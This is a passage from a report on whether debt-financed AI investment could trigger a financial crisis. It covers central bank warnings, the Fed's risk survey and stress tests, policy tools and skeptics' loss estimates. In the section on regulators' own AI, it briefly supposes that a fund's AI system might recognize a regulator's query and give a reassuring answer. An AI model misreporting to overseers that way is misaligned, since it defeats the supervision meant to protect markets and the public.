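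A fairer test is to look at every boom and count how many ended badly. Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You did this for American share prices in a 2019 study. They found 40 cases since 1926 in which an industry's shares had at least doubled within two years. In 21 of them, the shares fell by 40% or more during the next two years. Average returns after all 40 booms were unremarkable.

Steep rises in an industry's share prices have ended in a crash about half the time. But a crash in one industry's shares is only a correction, and few of the 21 crashes led to a financial crisis. Nobody has a comparable count of technology booms that companies financed with debt, and there have probably been too few for a reliable estimate.

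## What have central banks concluded, and what could they do?

Most central banks report once or twice a year on weaknesses that could turn a shock into a crisis. The reports are meant to list what could go wrong, so a warning in one is not a forecast. Still, the warnings about AI became much stronger between late 2025 and late 2026.

### How the official view changed

WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025), a news item from an American accountants' association, reports that 30% of the market professionals the Fed surveyed in autumn 2025 named AI as a possible shock. They worried mainly about share prices, which had risen on enthusiasm for AI. In January 2026, when companies had only begun to fund AI investment with debt instead of their own cash, BIS economists writing in a personal capacity still called the risks moderate.

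By June the BIS was more worried. In the press release for its annual report, *Global economic pressure points call for policy discipline* (2026), it said that optimism about AI might not last and that the financing was increasingly leveraged. The report also studied what happens when shares and credit fall together, with 2008 as one of its main examples.

Central banks made their strongest statements in November. The Fed published its stability report on November 13. On November 16, Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, said that AI and government debt stood out "very prominently" compared with a year earlier, according to Dow Jones' *ECB Urges Overhauls to Protect Financial System From AI, Government Debt* (2026). The same day, Barr gave *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), his fourth speech in a year that was entirely about AI. The ECB's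 review, published on November 18, referred to "historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles", as quoted by Lichtenberg.

The Fed published the minutes of its October meeting on the day of the ECB's review. Almost all participants had discussed the risk that returns on AI investment would disappoint investors, according to 樊. Most pointed to the fast growth of AI debt through complex and opaque structures, and a few to the concentration of risk in a handful of companies. Terms like "almost all" have a fairly exact meaning in Fed minutes. Up to 19 officials take part in a meeting and 12 of them vote, so "almost all" means nearly the whole leadership of the central bank.

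In late November the Bank of England said that risks to the global financial system had risen markedly in recent months. According to 金融界, the Bank thought that AI shares were still expensive after their fall and that trouble in one part of data-center financing could easily spread.

| Who and when | Judgment on AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| BIS economists, January 2026 | Risks moderate | Comparison with earlier booms, data on private loans |
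| BIS, June | Optimism may not last, and companies may overinvest | Market data and a contest model with a bad scenario |
| Fed policymakers, October | Disappointing returns are a risk | Discussion after a staff briefing |
| Fed report, November | Fast-growing debt and complex financing could create vulnerabilities | Data on debt, company commitments and bank lending |
| ECB, November | Parallels with the dot-com and subprime booms | Data on bonds and commitments |
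| Bank of England, November | Risks have risen markedly | Officials' judgment, based largely on market data |

Because the institutions mostly studied the same few borrowers and their officials read one another's work, their six similar warnings are weaker evidence than six independent ones would be. The main change in the facts was that borrowing grew faster in 2026 than most forecasts from the start of the year implied.

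### What the Fed's survey measures

The most quoted figure from November is that 87% of the Federal Reserve's contacts named AI as a risk, up from 50% in spring. The Fed's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* explains that New York Fed staff ask professionals at brokers, banks, investment funds and advisory firms which risks to financial stability they consider salient. The question covers roughly the next 12 to 18 months. The samples are small, with 20 contacts in spring and 23 in autumn, and the Fed said the results did not represent its own views, according to EconoTimes.

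The table converts the percentages in International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026) into numbers of people.

| Risk | Spring 2026 (of 20) | Autumn 2026 (of 23) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 (50%) | 20 (87%) |
| Fall in the prices of risky assets | 7 (35%) | 12 (52%) |
| Higher long-term interest rates | 4 (20%) | 11 (48%) |
| Cyberattacks | 4 (20%) | 10 (43%) |
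| Government debt | 6 (30%) | 10 (43%) |

The contacts mentioned all five risks more often in autumn than in spring. AI accounted for 10 of the 31 mentions in spring and 20 of the 63 in autumn, or 32% both times. The contacts had become more worried about AI, but their worry about the other four risks combined had grown by about the same proportion. They may also have stopped mentioning risks that were prominent in spring and are missing from the table.

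The 87% is the share of contacts who named AI, not the probability that AI will cause a crisis. If all 23 contacts thought that probability was 5%, they might all name AI, and the result would be 100%. If five thought it was 50% and the rest thought it was zero, the result would be 22%, although the average estimate would be higher, at about 11%.

The contacts also meant different things by AI. Some were thinking of weak earnings, some of complex financing and some of AI-driven cyberattacks. 樊 reports that they expected the worst consequences from cyberattacks and government debt, not from the risk they named most often.

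信報's *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*, a Hong Kong newspaper report, notes that the survey took place in September and October, before the midterm elections and the turmoil at Nvidia. The respondents were therefore not reacting to the worst of the sell-off, but these later events probably influenced how the press described the survey.

### What the stress tests cover

A stress test estimates how much capital banks would have left after a hypothetical disaster designed by the regulator. In the Fed's 2026 test, 32 large banks would have lost a combined $708 billion, including $625 billion on loans. Their main capital ratio would have fallen from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, according to *Fed Finds Large Banks Can Manage "Severely Adverse Stress"*. The ratio compares a bank's best-quality capital, mostly shareholders' money, with its assets, counting safe assets at less than full value.

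*US Banks Ace Fed's 2026 Stress Test* (Daly, 2026) describes the test's scenario as a real estate disaster. In it, unemployment rose to 10%, nearly as high as in Citrini's essay, and house prices fell by about 30%. Losses were more than twice the $300 billion in the worst mortgage example given earlier. The results suggest that large American banks could survive a severe wave of AI layoffs.

The test is less informative about data centers because it had no scenario in which AI tenants stop paying and chips lose their resale value. If the largest banks lost 10% of their nearly $1 trillion of AI-related exposure, that would add $100 billion to their losses from the recession. Assuming their risk-weighted assets are about $11 trillion, the capital ratio would fall by another 0.9 percentage points, to 10.3%. If they lost 40%, it would fall to about 7.6%. That is above the legal minimum of 4.5%,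 but many banks would have to stop paying dividends and would probably lend less. A 40% loss on the whole amount is close to impossible, since very profitable companies owe much of it.

The scenario used in a stress test can also hide a weakness. In the Fed's 2022 test, interest rates fell almost to zero, which would have raised the value of banks' bonds. Silicon Valley Bank, which was not in the test, failed the next year because rates had risen. In autumn 2026 American banks still had large unrealized losses on fixed-rate assets, and these would grow if long-term rates rose. A test in which AI disappoints while inflation keeps interest rates high would show whether the combination is dangerous.

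No central bank seems to have published a full stress test of banks with an AI scenario. The nearest substitutes test pieces of it:

- The ECB simulation by Cera and colleagues covered defaults on software loans, which cost euro area banks little.
- In October 2025 the IMF tested what would happen if investment funds and other nonbanks drew all their credit lines while banks' loans to them became riskier. Capital ratios fell by more than one percentage point at about 10% of American banks and 30% of European ones.
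- The Bank of England is running an exercise with banks, insurers and private-market fund managers. It asks how each would act in a severe global downturn and what their actions would do to the others.

The Bank of England's exercise is the most promising design, because testing banks one at a time misses the case in which everyone sells or stops lending together. The AI scenarios that Fed staff have begun to model describe the whole economy, so someone still has to estimate the losses they imply for particular loans.

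### Where the institutions differ

The Fed sees a possible benefit in circular financing. If a small computing company fails, a large chipmaker or cloud company that has guaranteed its debts could absorb the loss and protect lenders. The Fed adds that the guarantee leaves the large company more exposed than its balance sheet suggests. The ECB stresses that circular deals make it hard to tell how much demand is real. Both points are right, and which matters more depends on how many guarantees fall due at the same time.

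The Fed compared the buildout with the telecom boom of the 1990s, and the ECB added a more alarming comparison with subprime mortgages. The subprime comparison fits the financing's opacity better than its size, because private credit is much smaller than subprime lending was.

The BIS is more concerned than the others about government debt. If a fall in AI shares forced hedge funds to sell their government bonds, governments' borrowing costs could rise. It also says that high public debt leaves governments less room to respond to a crisis.

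The central banks all found the banks largely sound. The Fed called the American banking system "sound and resilient", with capital near a record high and much less pressure on deposits than in 2022. Household debt was low relative to GDP. The ECB said that high capital ratios were supporting euro area banks, and the Bank of England planned to lower some capital requirements.

Officials have been wrong about this before. In March 2007 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Fed, said the damage from subprime mortgages seemed "likely to be contained". Banks have much more capital today, which is a good reason to believe the reassurance this time. But in October some Fed policymakers warned that weaknesses in banks can appear quickly even when the first assessment looks good, and that the Fed's data may miss some firms' exposures, according to 樊.

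### Cutting interest rates

The Fed would cut interest rates in a crash, but in late 2026 it was raising them. *The Fed came close to an October rate hike, FOMC minutes show* (Rogers, 2026) reports that the September increase was the first since July 2023 and that some officials called the decision to pause in October "a close call". In mid-November traders saw a 92% chance of a rise to between 4% and 4.25% in December. *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (Central Banking, 2026) reports that some policymakers had floated a half-point increase. The Bank of England had raised its rate too, in October.

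The Fed could reverse course and cut rates, though inflation might prevent it. With its rate at 3.75% to 4%, it has room for almost four points of cuts, compared with the 4.75 points it cut in 2001. Many officials said in October that the AI buildout was itself raising prices, because data centers compete for scarce chips and equipment. A bust would remove that pressure, so the Fed might be able to cut sooner than traders expected in November. But the Fed could do nothing about inflation caused by expensive energy.

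Rate cuts help borrowers with floating-rate loans quickly. The software company in the earlier example owed 700 at 10% and earned 70, all of which went on interest. A cut of two percentage points would lower its interest bill to 56. The company would be able to keep paying its lenders for longer, but the cut would not bring back customers who had switched to an AI product.

Rate cuts may not help borrowers who need long-term loans, since investors set long-term yields. Between September 2024 and January 2025, the Fed cut its rate by one percentage point, but the yield on 10-year government bonds rose from about 3.6% to 4.8%. If the same thing happened during an AI bust, data-center developers would have to refinance at higher rates.

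Several Fed officials also argued in October that interest rates are the wrong tool for trouble in one market. A cut large enough to rescue neoclouds would affect every borrower in the country.

### Emergency loans and bond purchases

Some Fed officials want banks to prepare collateral for emergency loans in advance, which Silicon Valley Bank had failed to do. Private credit funds and insurers generally cannot borrow from the Fed. A fund that needs $100 million to pay departing investors could ask its bank for a loan, and the bank could raise the cash from the Fed. But the bank would have to repay the Fed even if the fund defaulted, so it will not lend if it doubts the fund can repay. Many American life insurers can also borrow from the Federal Home Loan Banks, a group of lenders set up by the government. Since 2025, the Bank of England has been ready to lend directly to insurers and pension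 funds in a crisis, but only against British government bonds, so data-center loans would not qualify as collateral.

The Fed can lend more widely in an emergency if the US Treasury agrees. In March 2020 it promised to buy corporate bonds, with capacity for $750 billion. Companies could borrow again within days, and the Fed bought only about $14 billion. The promise worked because investors feared a shortage of buyers more than a wave of defaults.

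Emergency lending by the Fed would work less well for AI loans than for corporate bonds, which trade publicly and have market prices. The Fed would have to guess what a private loan to a half-built data center was worth. It also cannot restore lost value through emergency lending. A Fed loan could let a lender that had taken over a failed data center wait before selling, but the chips would keep getting older.

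Some Fed officials have considered a new program for buying assets purely to calm markets. Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, said in November that any such program should be temporary and that the Fed should sell the assets once markets had recovered. The bond purchases the Fed began in March 2020 were also meant to calm the market at first, but they turned into economic stimulus and lasted until 2022.

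In autumn 2022, British pension funds that had borrowed against government bonds were selling them in a fire sale. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds over 13 trading days and had sold them all by the following January. A similar program could help if hedge funds dumped government bonds to cover losses on AI shares, but it would do little for lenders that had financed empty data centers.

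### Capital buffers and limits on leverage

Regulators can require banks to hold extra capital in good times and release it in bad ones. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, a 2% buffer is $20 billion, and releasing it lets the bank absorb that much in losses without cutting its lending. The American version of this buffer has been at zero since regulators introduced it, so they have nothing to release. A few Fed officials suggested in October that banks should hold more capital.

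Higher requirements for banks can push lending to funds that face no such rules, which is partly how private credit grew so large. Vujčić wants to deal with the funds directly, and has called on European authorities to consider leverage limits for hedge funds and minimum "haircuts", the share of a bond's price that the buyer can't borrow. If lenders accept no haircut, they put no limit on a fund's leverage. With a 2% haircut, a fund can hold at most 50 times its own capital in bonds, and a 5% haircut lowers the maximum to 20 times.

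Vujčić also said that funds should offer withdrawals only on terms that suit their assets, and that money market funds, which people use like bank accounts, should hold more cash. Most of these changes would need new laws or action by securities regulators, so the ECB can only ask for them.

Higher haircuts would also be difficult to time. If regulators raised them now, the most leveraged hedge funds would have to sell bonds. A long transition would reduce that risk, but the funds might still be highly leveraged when AI shares next fell.

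### Disclosure

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* that complexity and financial innovation are now the Fed's challenge, as inflation was a few years ago. The largest banks already give the Fed details of individual corporate loans. The Fed could use these details to count the loans that depend on the same tenant or the same chipmaker's guarantee, and publish the totals without naming anyone.

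Central banks have much less power over the companies themselves. In the United States, the securities regulator and an independent accounting board decide what listed companies must disclose. A useful rule would make these companies report when the tenant can leave each large lease and the most they could owe under each guarantee. Investors could then estimate what the off-balance-sheet commitments would cost in a bust. The rule would still not cover OpenAI and other private companies, unless listed companies had to name their largest counterparties.

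Publishing bad news about banks can reassure investors, although regulators sometimes fear it will start a panic. In May 2009, the Fed published stress test results for each of the 19 largest American banks, and ten of them needed a combined $75 billion of new capital. Investors were relieved because they now knew which banks were weak and the government had promised to supply any capital the banks could not raise. Publishing losses without a plan to cover them could go much worse.

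### Should authorities build their own AI?

Danielsson and Uthemann's model suggests that AI could make runs faster and more complete. They think central banks will be too slow if they rely on meetings and phone calls, and they propose that authorities build their own AI systems and connect them to those of private firms.

Suppose a regulator uses an AI system to query the AI systems of 20 funds about what each fund would sell if share prices fell 5%. Each fund would sell $2 billion, or $40 billion in total. If the market can absorb only $25 billion without another large fall, the regulator has found a possible spiral of selling and falling prices before it happens. The regulator can then check how the planned sales would change if the central bank offered to lend. The funds never have to reveal what they own, which is an advantage over ordinary reporting.

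The answers might not be reliable, because a fund can change its system the next day and a system that recognizes a regulator's question could give a reassuring answer. Authorities also pay their staff less than trading firms do and might have to buy their models from the same few companies, in which case the regulator's AI could miss the same problems as the systems it was checking.

Danielsson and Uthemann also want emergency loans that start automatically once markets meet certain conditions. Such a program could act within minutes, and private AI systems would be less likely to join a run if they could predict the help. But traders could learn where the trigger was and push prices toward it to get the loans.

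### When investors expect a rescue

Emergency help can make the next crisis more likely, because lenders who expect the government to rescue them may charge less interest, which makes borrowing more profitable even if no rescue ever happens. Suppose a fund has 10 of its own capital, borrows 40, and earns 8% on assets of 50. If its lenders expect a rescue, they may charge 5%. The fund then earns 4, pays 2 in interest, and makes a 20% return on its capital. If the lenders think they could lose their money, they may charge 7%, and the fund's return drops to 12%.

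The BIS worries that when central banks step in to calm the government bond market, hedge funds learn that they can take large positions safely, and governments learn that they can keep borrowing. Frank Smets, who runs the BIS's economics department, said that intervention has "side effects for market and fiscal discipline".

In November 2025 Sarah Friar of OpenAI suggested that the government could provide a "backstop" for financing chips. She soon said OpenAI was not seeking one, and David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout for the industry. Lenders may not believe such promises, because the American government had rules against protecting uninsured deposits before it protected those at Silicon Valley Bank.

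Authorities can reduce the problem by protecting payments and deposits while letting a failed developer's shareholders and lenders take their losses. The next developer will then have to pay more to borrow. Letting lenders take losses is easier when they are a few private credit funds than when they are life insurers that millions of families rely on.

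## Is the fear overstated?

Many economists who think investors are overpaying for AI still doubt that a fall in prices would cause a financial crisis. Showing that prices are too high takes different evidence from showing that a fall would cause a crisis.

### A bubble is not a crisis

A bubble is the part of an asset's price that its expected future income does not justify. If a share sells for $100 and a reasonable forecast of its income is worth $70, the bubble is $30. There was a bubble in dot-com shares, but few banks failed when it burst. Loans to software companies could cause heavy losses even without a bubble in AI shares, because those loans go bad when AI succeeds.

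Economists disagree about whether AI is a bubble. In Krugman's *bubbel trubbel* (2026), a conversation recorded on November 12, Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, called AI "probably a bubble." Jason Furman, who held the same job under President Obama, would not rule it out but distrusted his own judgment because he had called Tesla a bubble in April 2017, and its shares have since risen about 2,000%. He also said that even a small chance of Anthropic taking over most of the economy could justify the company's price.

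As of May 2026, *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* found that chipmakers and the largest cloud companies had profits to support much of their value, while private AI developers, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-center projects looked more like bubbles. Lenders to those weaker companies face the most risk.

Suppose one investor puts the chance that an AI bubble bursts at 80%, and the chance that a burst would cause a financial crisis at 10%. Another puts the chances at 20% and 40%. Both arrive at an 8% chance of a crisis that starts this way, although they would give opposite advice about buying AI shares.

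### Profitable borrowers

In his speech *AI, the Economy, and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve vice chair Jefferson (2025) drew three contrasts with the dot-com era. The leading AI companies had large and growing profits, while many dot-com companies had earned little or nothing. AI shares were also cheaper relative to earnings than dot-com shares had been at their peak. And investors had been more selective, since about 50 listed companies focused on AI, compared with more than 1,000 listed dot-coms.

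A year later, the first two contrasts still hold. The ratio of large American companies' share prices to their expected earnings even fell, because earnings forecasts rose, according to 樊. The number of listed companies is weaker evidence because, as Jefferson acknowledged, many AI companies are private.

Jefferson also said that AI companies had generally relied little on debt, but warned that this could change. It changed within months, as the hyperscalers' spending outgrew the cash from their operations. The table uses third-quarter 2026 figures from 央广网's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), a Chinese report on the companies' results.

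| Company | Free cash flow | Cloud revenue | Cloud growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | $46.0 billion | 39% |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | $30.7 billion | 103% |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | No comparable business | n/a |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | $33.2 billion | 48% |

Together, the four companies spent about $26 billion more than their operations brought in. Some of that came from one-off items, such as a $5.2 billion EU fine that Alphabet paid, but Microsoft's result looked better because some suppliers delivered late. The rating agency S&P Global expects free cash flow at six large companies, including Oracle and SpaceX, to stay negative through 2027 and recover by 2029.

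Negative free cash flow is much less dangerous than an operating loss, because a company can stop it by building less. Meta's operations brought in $32.8 billion in cash during the quarter, and it spent $34.9 billion on capex. A 10% cut in capex would have made its free cash flow positive again.

A cut in capex would help Meta's bondholders but hurt companies that depend on its orders. The four companies plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capex in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). If they all cut that by 10%, contractors, chipmakers and other suppliers would lose about $73 billion of sales in a year. Jefferson's argument is therefore a good reason to trust hyperscalers' bonds but gives little reason to trust loans to a neocloud.

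### Sturdier banks and households

In November 2025 Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, said that AI's funding did not resemble the risks that led to the Great Recession, according to Treasury Today's *Fed governors explore AI financial-stability risk* (2025). The Fed's report a year later supports her view on households, whose debt was below its historical median relative to GDP. Most homeowners also had substantial equity in their homes. In 2008, millions of Americans owed more than their houses were worth, so they could not repay their mortgages by selling.

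According to the same report, however, the share of car loans behind on payments was well above its historical median. Business debt had been falling relative to GDP but was still in the top quarter of its historical range.

Moderate household debt is also more reassuring about disappointment than about disruption, because a family's debts stay the same when AI cuts its pay.

High bank capital is the best reason to doubt that AI losses would stop banks from lending. But Cook worried about loans outside the banks. She said that complexity and links with leveraged firms "create more channels through which unexpected losses in private credit could spread". In November 2026, the ECB likewise found that banks' capital was high but that funds and insurers were vulnerable to many of their assets losing value at once.

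### How much does the economy depend on data centers?

In the first half of 2025, investment in information-processing equipment and software made up only 4% of American GDP but accounted for 92% of its growth. Fortune (2025) attributed that calculation to Furman, who thought lower interest rates and electricity prices might have made up for about half of the lost growth without the AI boom. A headline on Columbia Business School's *The data center dilemma* went further and suggested that the United States could "be in a recession" without data centers.

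However, most of the equipment in an American data center is imported. If a company spends $100 on a project and $75 of it goes to foreign suppliers, the project adds only $25 to American GDP. The 92% figure includes the investment without subtracting the imports.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Fed's main model of the American economy to estimate how much the boom had raised GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Assuming that 75% of the extra spending went on imports, Furman found that the buildout had raised GDP by about 0.3%. Including the effect of the stock-market boom, which made households richer, the total was 0.6%.

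In Furman's simulation, ending the buildout and erasing the gains in AI shares would take about half a percentage point off growth in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. He called that "nothing resembling a recession". Krugman noted in the conversation with Furman and Bernstein that much of the pain would fall on Taiwan and South Korea, where many of the suppliers are.

A larger fall in share prices would do more damage. In *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, a presentation for the Economic Policy Institute, Bivens estimated that a $10 trillion loss of household wealth would cut spending by $200 billion, or about 0.65% of GDP. He assumed that people spend 2 cents less for each dollar they lose. The 3 cents used earlier gives a cut of about 1% of GDP. By either estimate, the economy would probably slow sharply but might not shrink.

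Krugman (2026) disagrees in *After the Bubble Bursts*. Based on the history of burst bubbles, he argues that the end of an AI bubble would almost surely cause a recession, probably worse than the one after the dot-com boom, and that unemployment would stay high for years. He also doubts that politicians would help much. In the November conversation, he predicted that Congress and the White House would fail to agree on any spending package if a bust came within two years, according to Raw Story's *‘Terrifies me’: Economists reveal what Trump may do in coming tech meltdown* (2026). Furman declined to predict what President Trump would do.

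Furman's estimate is strong evidence that the United States could stop building data centers without a deep recession if everything else kept working, but it is weaker evidence about a financial crisis. The Fed's model is roughly symmetric, so it treats a bust much like a boom in reverse. Real busts can be worse because falling prices can force leveraged investors to sell, whereas booms don't force anyone to buy. Furman presented the result as the output of one model, not "the definitive truth".

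### Is the revenue real?

Cloud companies are selling a lot of computing power. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet took in about $110 billion of cloud revenue in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 56% more than a year earlier. Amazon's cloud business grew faster than it had in almost five years. Microsoft's customers have signed contracts for $677 billion of future purchases, 73% more than a year earlier.

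Companies that develop AI models have also grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable part of the American software industry's output, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists. Most American companies still used AI lightly or not at all when the economists did their analysis, mainly in June. That leaves plenty of room for sales to grow, but it may also mean that many companies have not found a use worth paying for.

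Bernstein estimated the industry's AI revenue at just under $300 billion. He thinks it would take $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify the roughly $6 trillion of spending planned through 2030. To close that gap in four years, revenue would have to grow by 61% a year to reach $2 trillion, or by 78% a year to reach $3 trillion. The three cloud businesses are growing almost fast enough to meet the lower target, but their revenue includes ordinary storage and computing, and growth usually slows as a business gets larger.

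Some of the revenue also depends on investors' enthusiasm for AI. OpenAI's promise to buy $250 billion of cloud services could make up more than a third of Microsoft's contracts, if most of it is still outstanding. To pay for them, OpenAI will need to keep raising money or increase its sales.

Furman doubts that AI developers can keep their customers. He points out that a user who complains to Claude about its price may get advice on moving to ChatGPT, along with a file that makes the move easier. He also thinks older models are good enough for most purposes. Revenue can therefore grow quickly while profits remain too small to repay the investment.

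Competition has not yet made computing power cheap. If it had, cloud companies' profit margins should have been much lower in the third quarter, when Alphabet's cloud business had an operating margin of 36% and Amazon's had one of almost 39%.

### How large could the losses be?

A lender's expected loss is the amount it has lent, times the share of that amount expected to default, times the share of the defaulted amount it expects to lose. If 30% of the $1.1 trillion of public AI debt defaulted and lenders lost half of the defaulted amount, the loss would be $165 billion.

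A 30% default rate is severe. In 2002, the worst year of the telecom bust, 12.8% of high-yield bonds defaulted. Highly rated technology companies issued most of the AI debt sold in 2026. If companies that keep paying owe three-quarters of the $1.1 trillion, the overall default rate would be only 25% even if every other borrower defaulted.

The table keeps the same default rate and loss given default but adds other kinds of exposure. The $500 billion of private loans is an assumption, because nobody has a reliable figure. The last column compares each loss with American banks' capital of roughly $2 trillion, as if banks held all the debt.

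| What the estimate includes | Exposure | Loss | Share of bank capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public debt | $1.1 trillion | $165 billion | 8% |
| Public debt and private loans | $1.6 trillion | $240 billion | 12% |
| The same, plus commitments at today's value | $3.3 trillion | $495 billion | 25% |
| The same, but with commitments at face value | $4.6 trillion | $690 billion | 35% |

The rows with commitments overstate the loss, because they can count both a developer's debt and the rent that will repay it, and because most of the promises come from very profitable companies. Lichtenberg reported that Fed governor Michael Barr called the $3 trillion a "potential maximum nominal value". The table converts it to today's value using the earlier example of a 20-year lease, whose payments are worth about 57% of their total at a 6% interest rate.

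In April 2009, the IMF estimated that write-downs on American loans and securities would reach $2.7 trillion between 2007 and 2010. The $165 billion loss is about 6% of that, and the $690 billion loss is about 26%. Lenders would need $18 trillion at stake to lose $2.7 trillion at the same loss rates. Banks also had much less capital then, a little over $1 trillion in 2007. In the Fed's 2026 stress test, the largest banks took $708 billion in hypothetical losses and still met their capital requirements.

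This comparison is the skeptics' best evidence. It shows that defaults on AI debt alone probably could not make the American banking system insolvent in 2026. But the debt is still growing. A study presented at the Brookings Institution, an American policy research center, projects $10.3 trillion of spending on the buildout from 2025 to 2032 (Brookings, *The $10 trillion question*, 2026). If companies borrowed half of that and repaid none of it before a bust, the same loss rates would produce about $770 billion in losses, excluding commitments.

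Bondholders can also lose money without a default. Suppose investors demanded another two percentage points of interest on all $1.1 trillion of public AI debt. If the bonds had ten years left to run, their prices would fall by about 14%, or roughly $150 billion. A pension fund could wait for repayment, but a hedge fund that had borrowed to buy the bonds might have to sell.

### Loss estimates also looked small in 2007

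In July 2007 Fed chairman Ben Bernanke told Congress that estimates of losses from subprime mortgages ranged from $50 billion to $100 billion. The following April, the IMF put losses on all American home loans and related securities at about $565 billion. A year later its estimate was $2.7 trillion, which also covered commercial property, consumer loans and company debt.

Part of the increase came from counting more kinds of loans. But many of those loans went bad because of the crisis itself. Banks that had lost money on mortgages lent less, companies laid off workers, and borrowers without subprime mortgages then defaulted. A calculation based only on the first bad loans misses such later losses, and the $165 billion figure has the same weakness.

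How much a first loss grows depends on who takes it. Nvidia's shareholders lost more than $2.5 trillion between early October and November 20, 2026, about 15 times the $165 billion, but banks kept lending. Most of these shareholders, unlike Lehman Brothers, had not borrowed to buy their assets.

The pool of loans that could go bad was also larger in 2007. Americans owed more than $10 trillion on their homes, and falling house prices reduced the value of the collateral behind most of that debt. A fall in AI chip prices would do the same to a much smaller group of loans. But many of the same types of borrower could default if AI also cut office workers' pay.

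Derivatives made the losses of 2007 harder to trace, because investors could bet on mortgages they didn't own. Investors can now buy insurance against default on AI companies' bonds, and its cost had risen sharply by early November 2026, according to Krugman. Anyone can look up that price, but it is much harder to find out who sold the insurance and whether they could pay.

The mistake of 2007 is a good reason to distrust a small loss estimate when the holders are leveraged or unknown, but it does not show that every small estimate is wrong. In 2001 many people made the opposite mistake of expecting telecom loans to cause a banking disaster, but the banks absorbed the losses.

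### Do the two shocks cancel out?

Another reason for calm is that AI seems unable to both fall short of expectations and disrupt software companies, so the financial system would lose money on data centers or on software loans, but not on both. Share prices in 2026 partly fit this idea, since software companies had their worst months early in the year and chipmakers had theirs in the autumn.

Lenders benefit less from holding both. BIS estimated that direct lending funds had about 15% of their portfolios in AI and information technology companies, and software made up 19% of direct loans. The two categories may overlap, but suppose a fund has lent 100, including 15 to data centers and another 19 to software companies, and borrowed half the money, so its own capital is 50. Data-center loans lose 15% of their value in a bad case, as in the table above, and software loans lose 24%, as in the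 ECB's severe simulation.

| What happens to AI | Loss on data centers | Loss on software | Total loss | Share of the fund's capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It improves slowly and sells well enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| It disappoints | 2.3 | 0 | 2.3 | 4.5% |
| It succeeds and stays expensive | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 9.1% |
| It succeeds but becomes very cheap | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 13.6% |

(The losses are rounded.)

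Diversification helps this fund. If it had put all 34 into software, its worst loss would be 16.3% of its capital. But the fund still loses money in three of the four cases and, as a lender, never makes a large profit to offset the losses.

The mix protects the fund least when AI is capable but cheap, which is more likely if competing models are interchangeable, as Furman suggests. High cloud margins and rising rents for many chips suggest this was not happening on a large scale in late 2026, but a glut of new chips could change that within a year or two.

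The shocks could also come one after the other. A fund might lose money on software companies in 2027, then have less capital to absorb losses on data centers when leases expire in 2029. Losses on one group of loans could also cause losses on the other, if a fund that had lost money on data centers refused to renew a sound software company's loan.

A bust could also speed up the replacement of workers. Furman said his deepest fear was a recession in which companies lay people off, use AI to do their work, and never hire them back. Investors could lose money because AI companies earned too little, and banks could then lose money on loans to workers whom AI had replaced.
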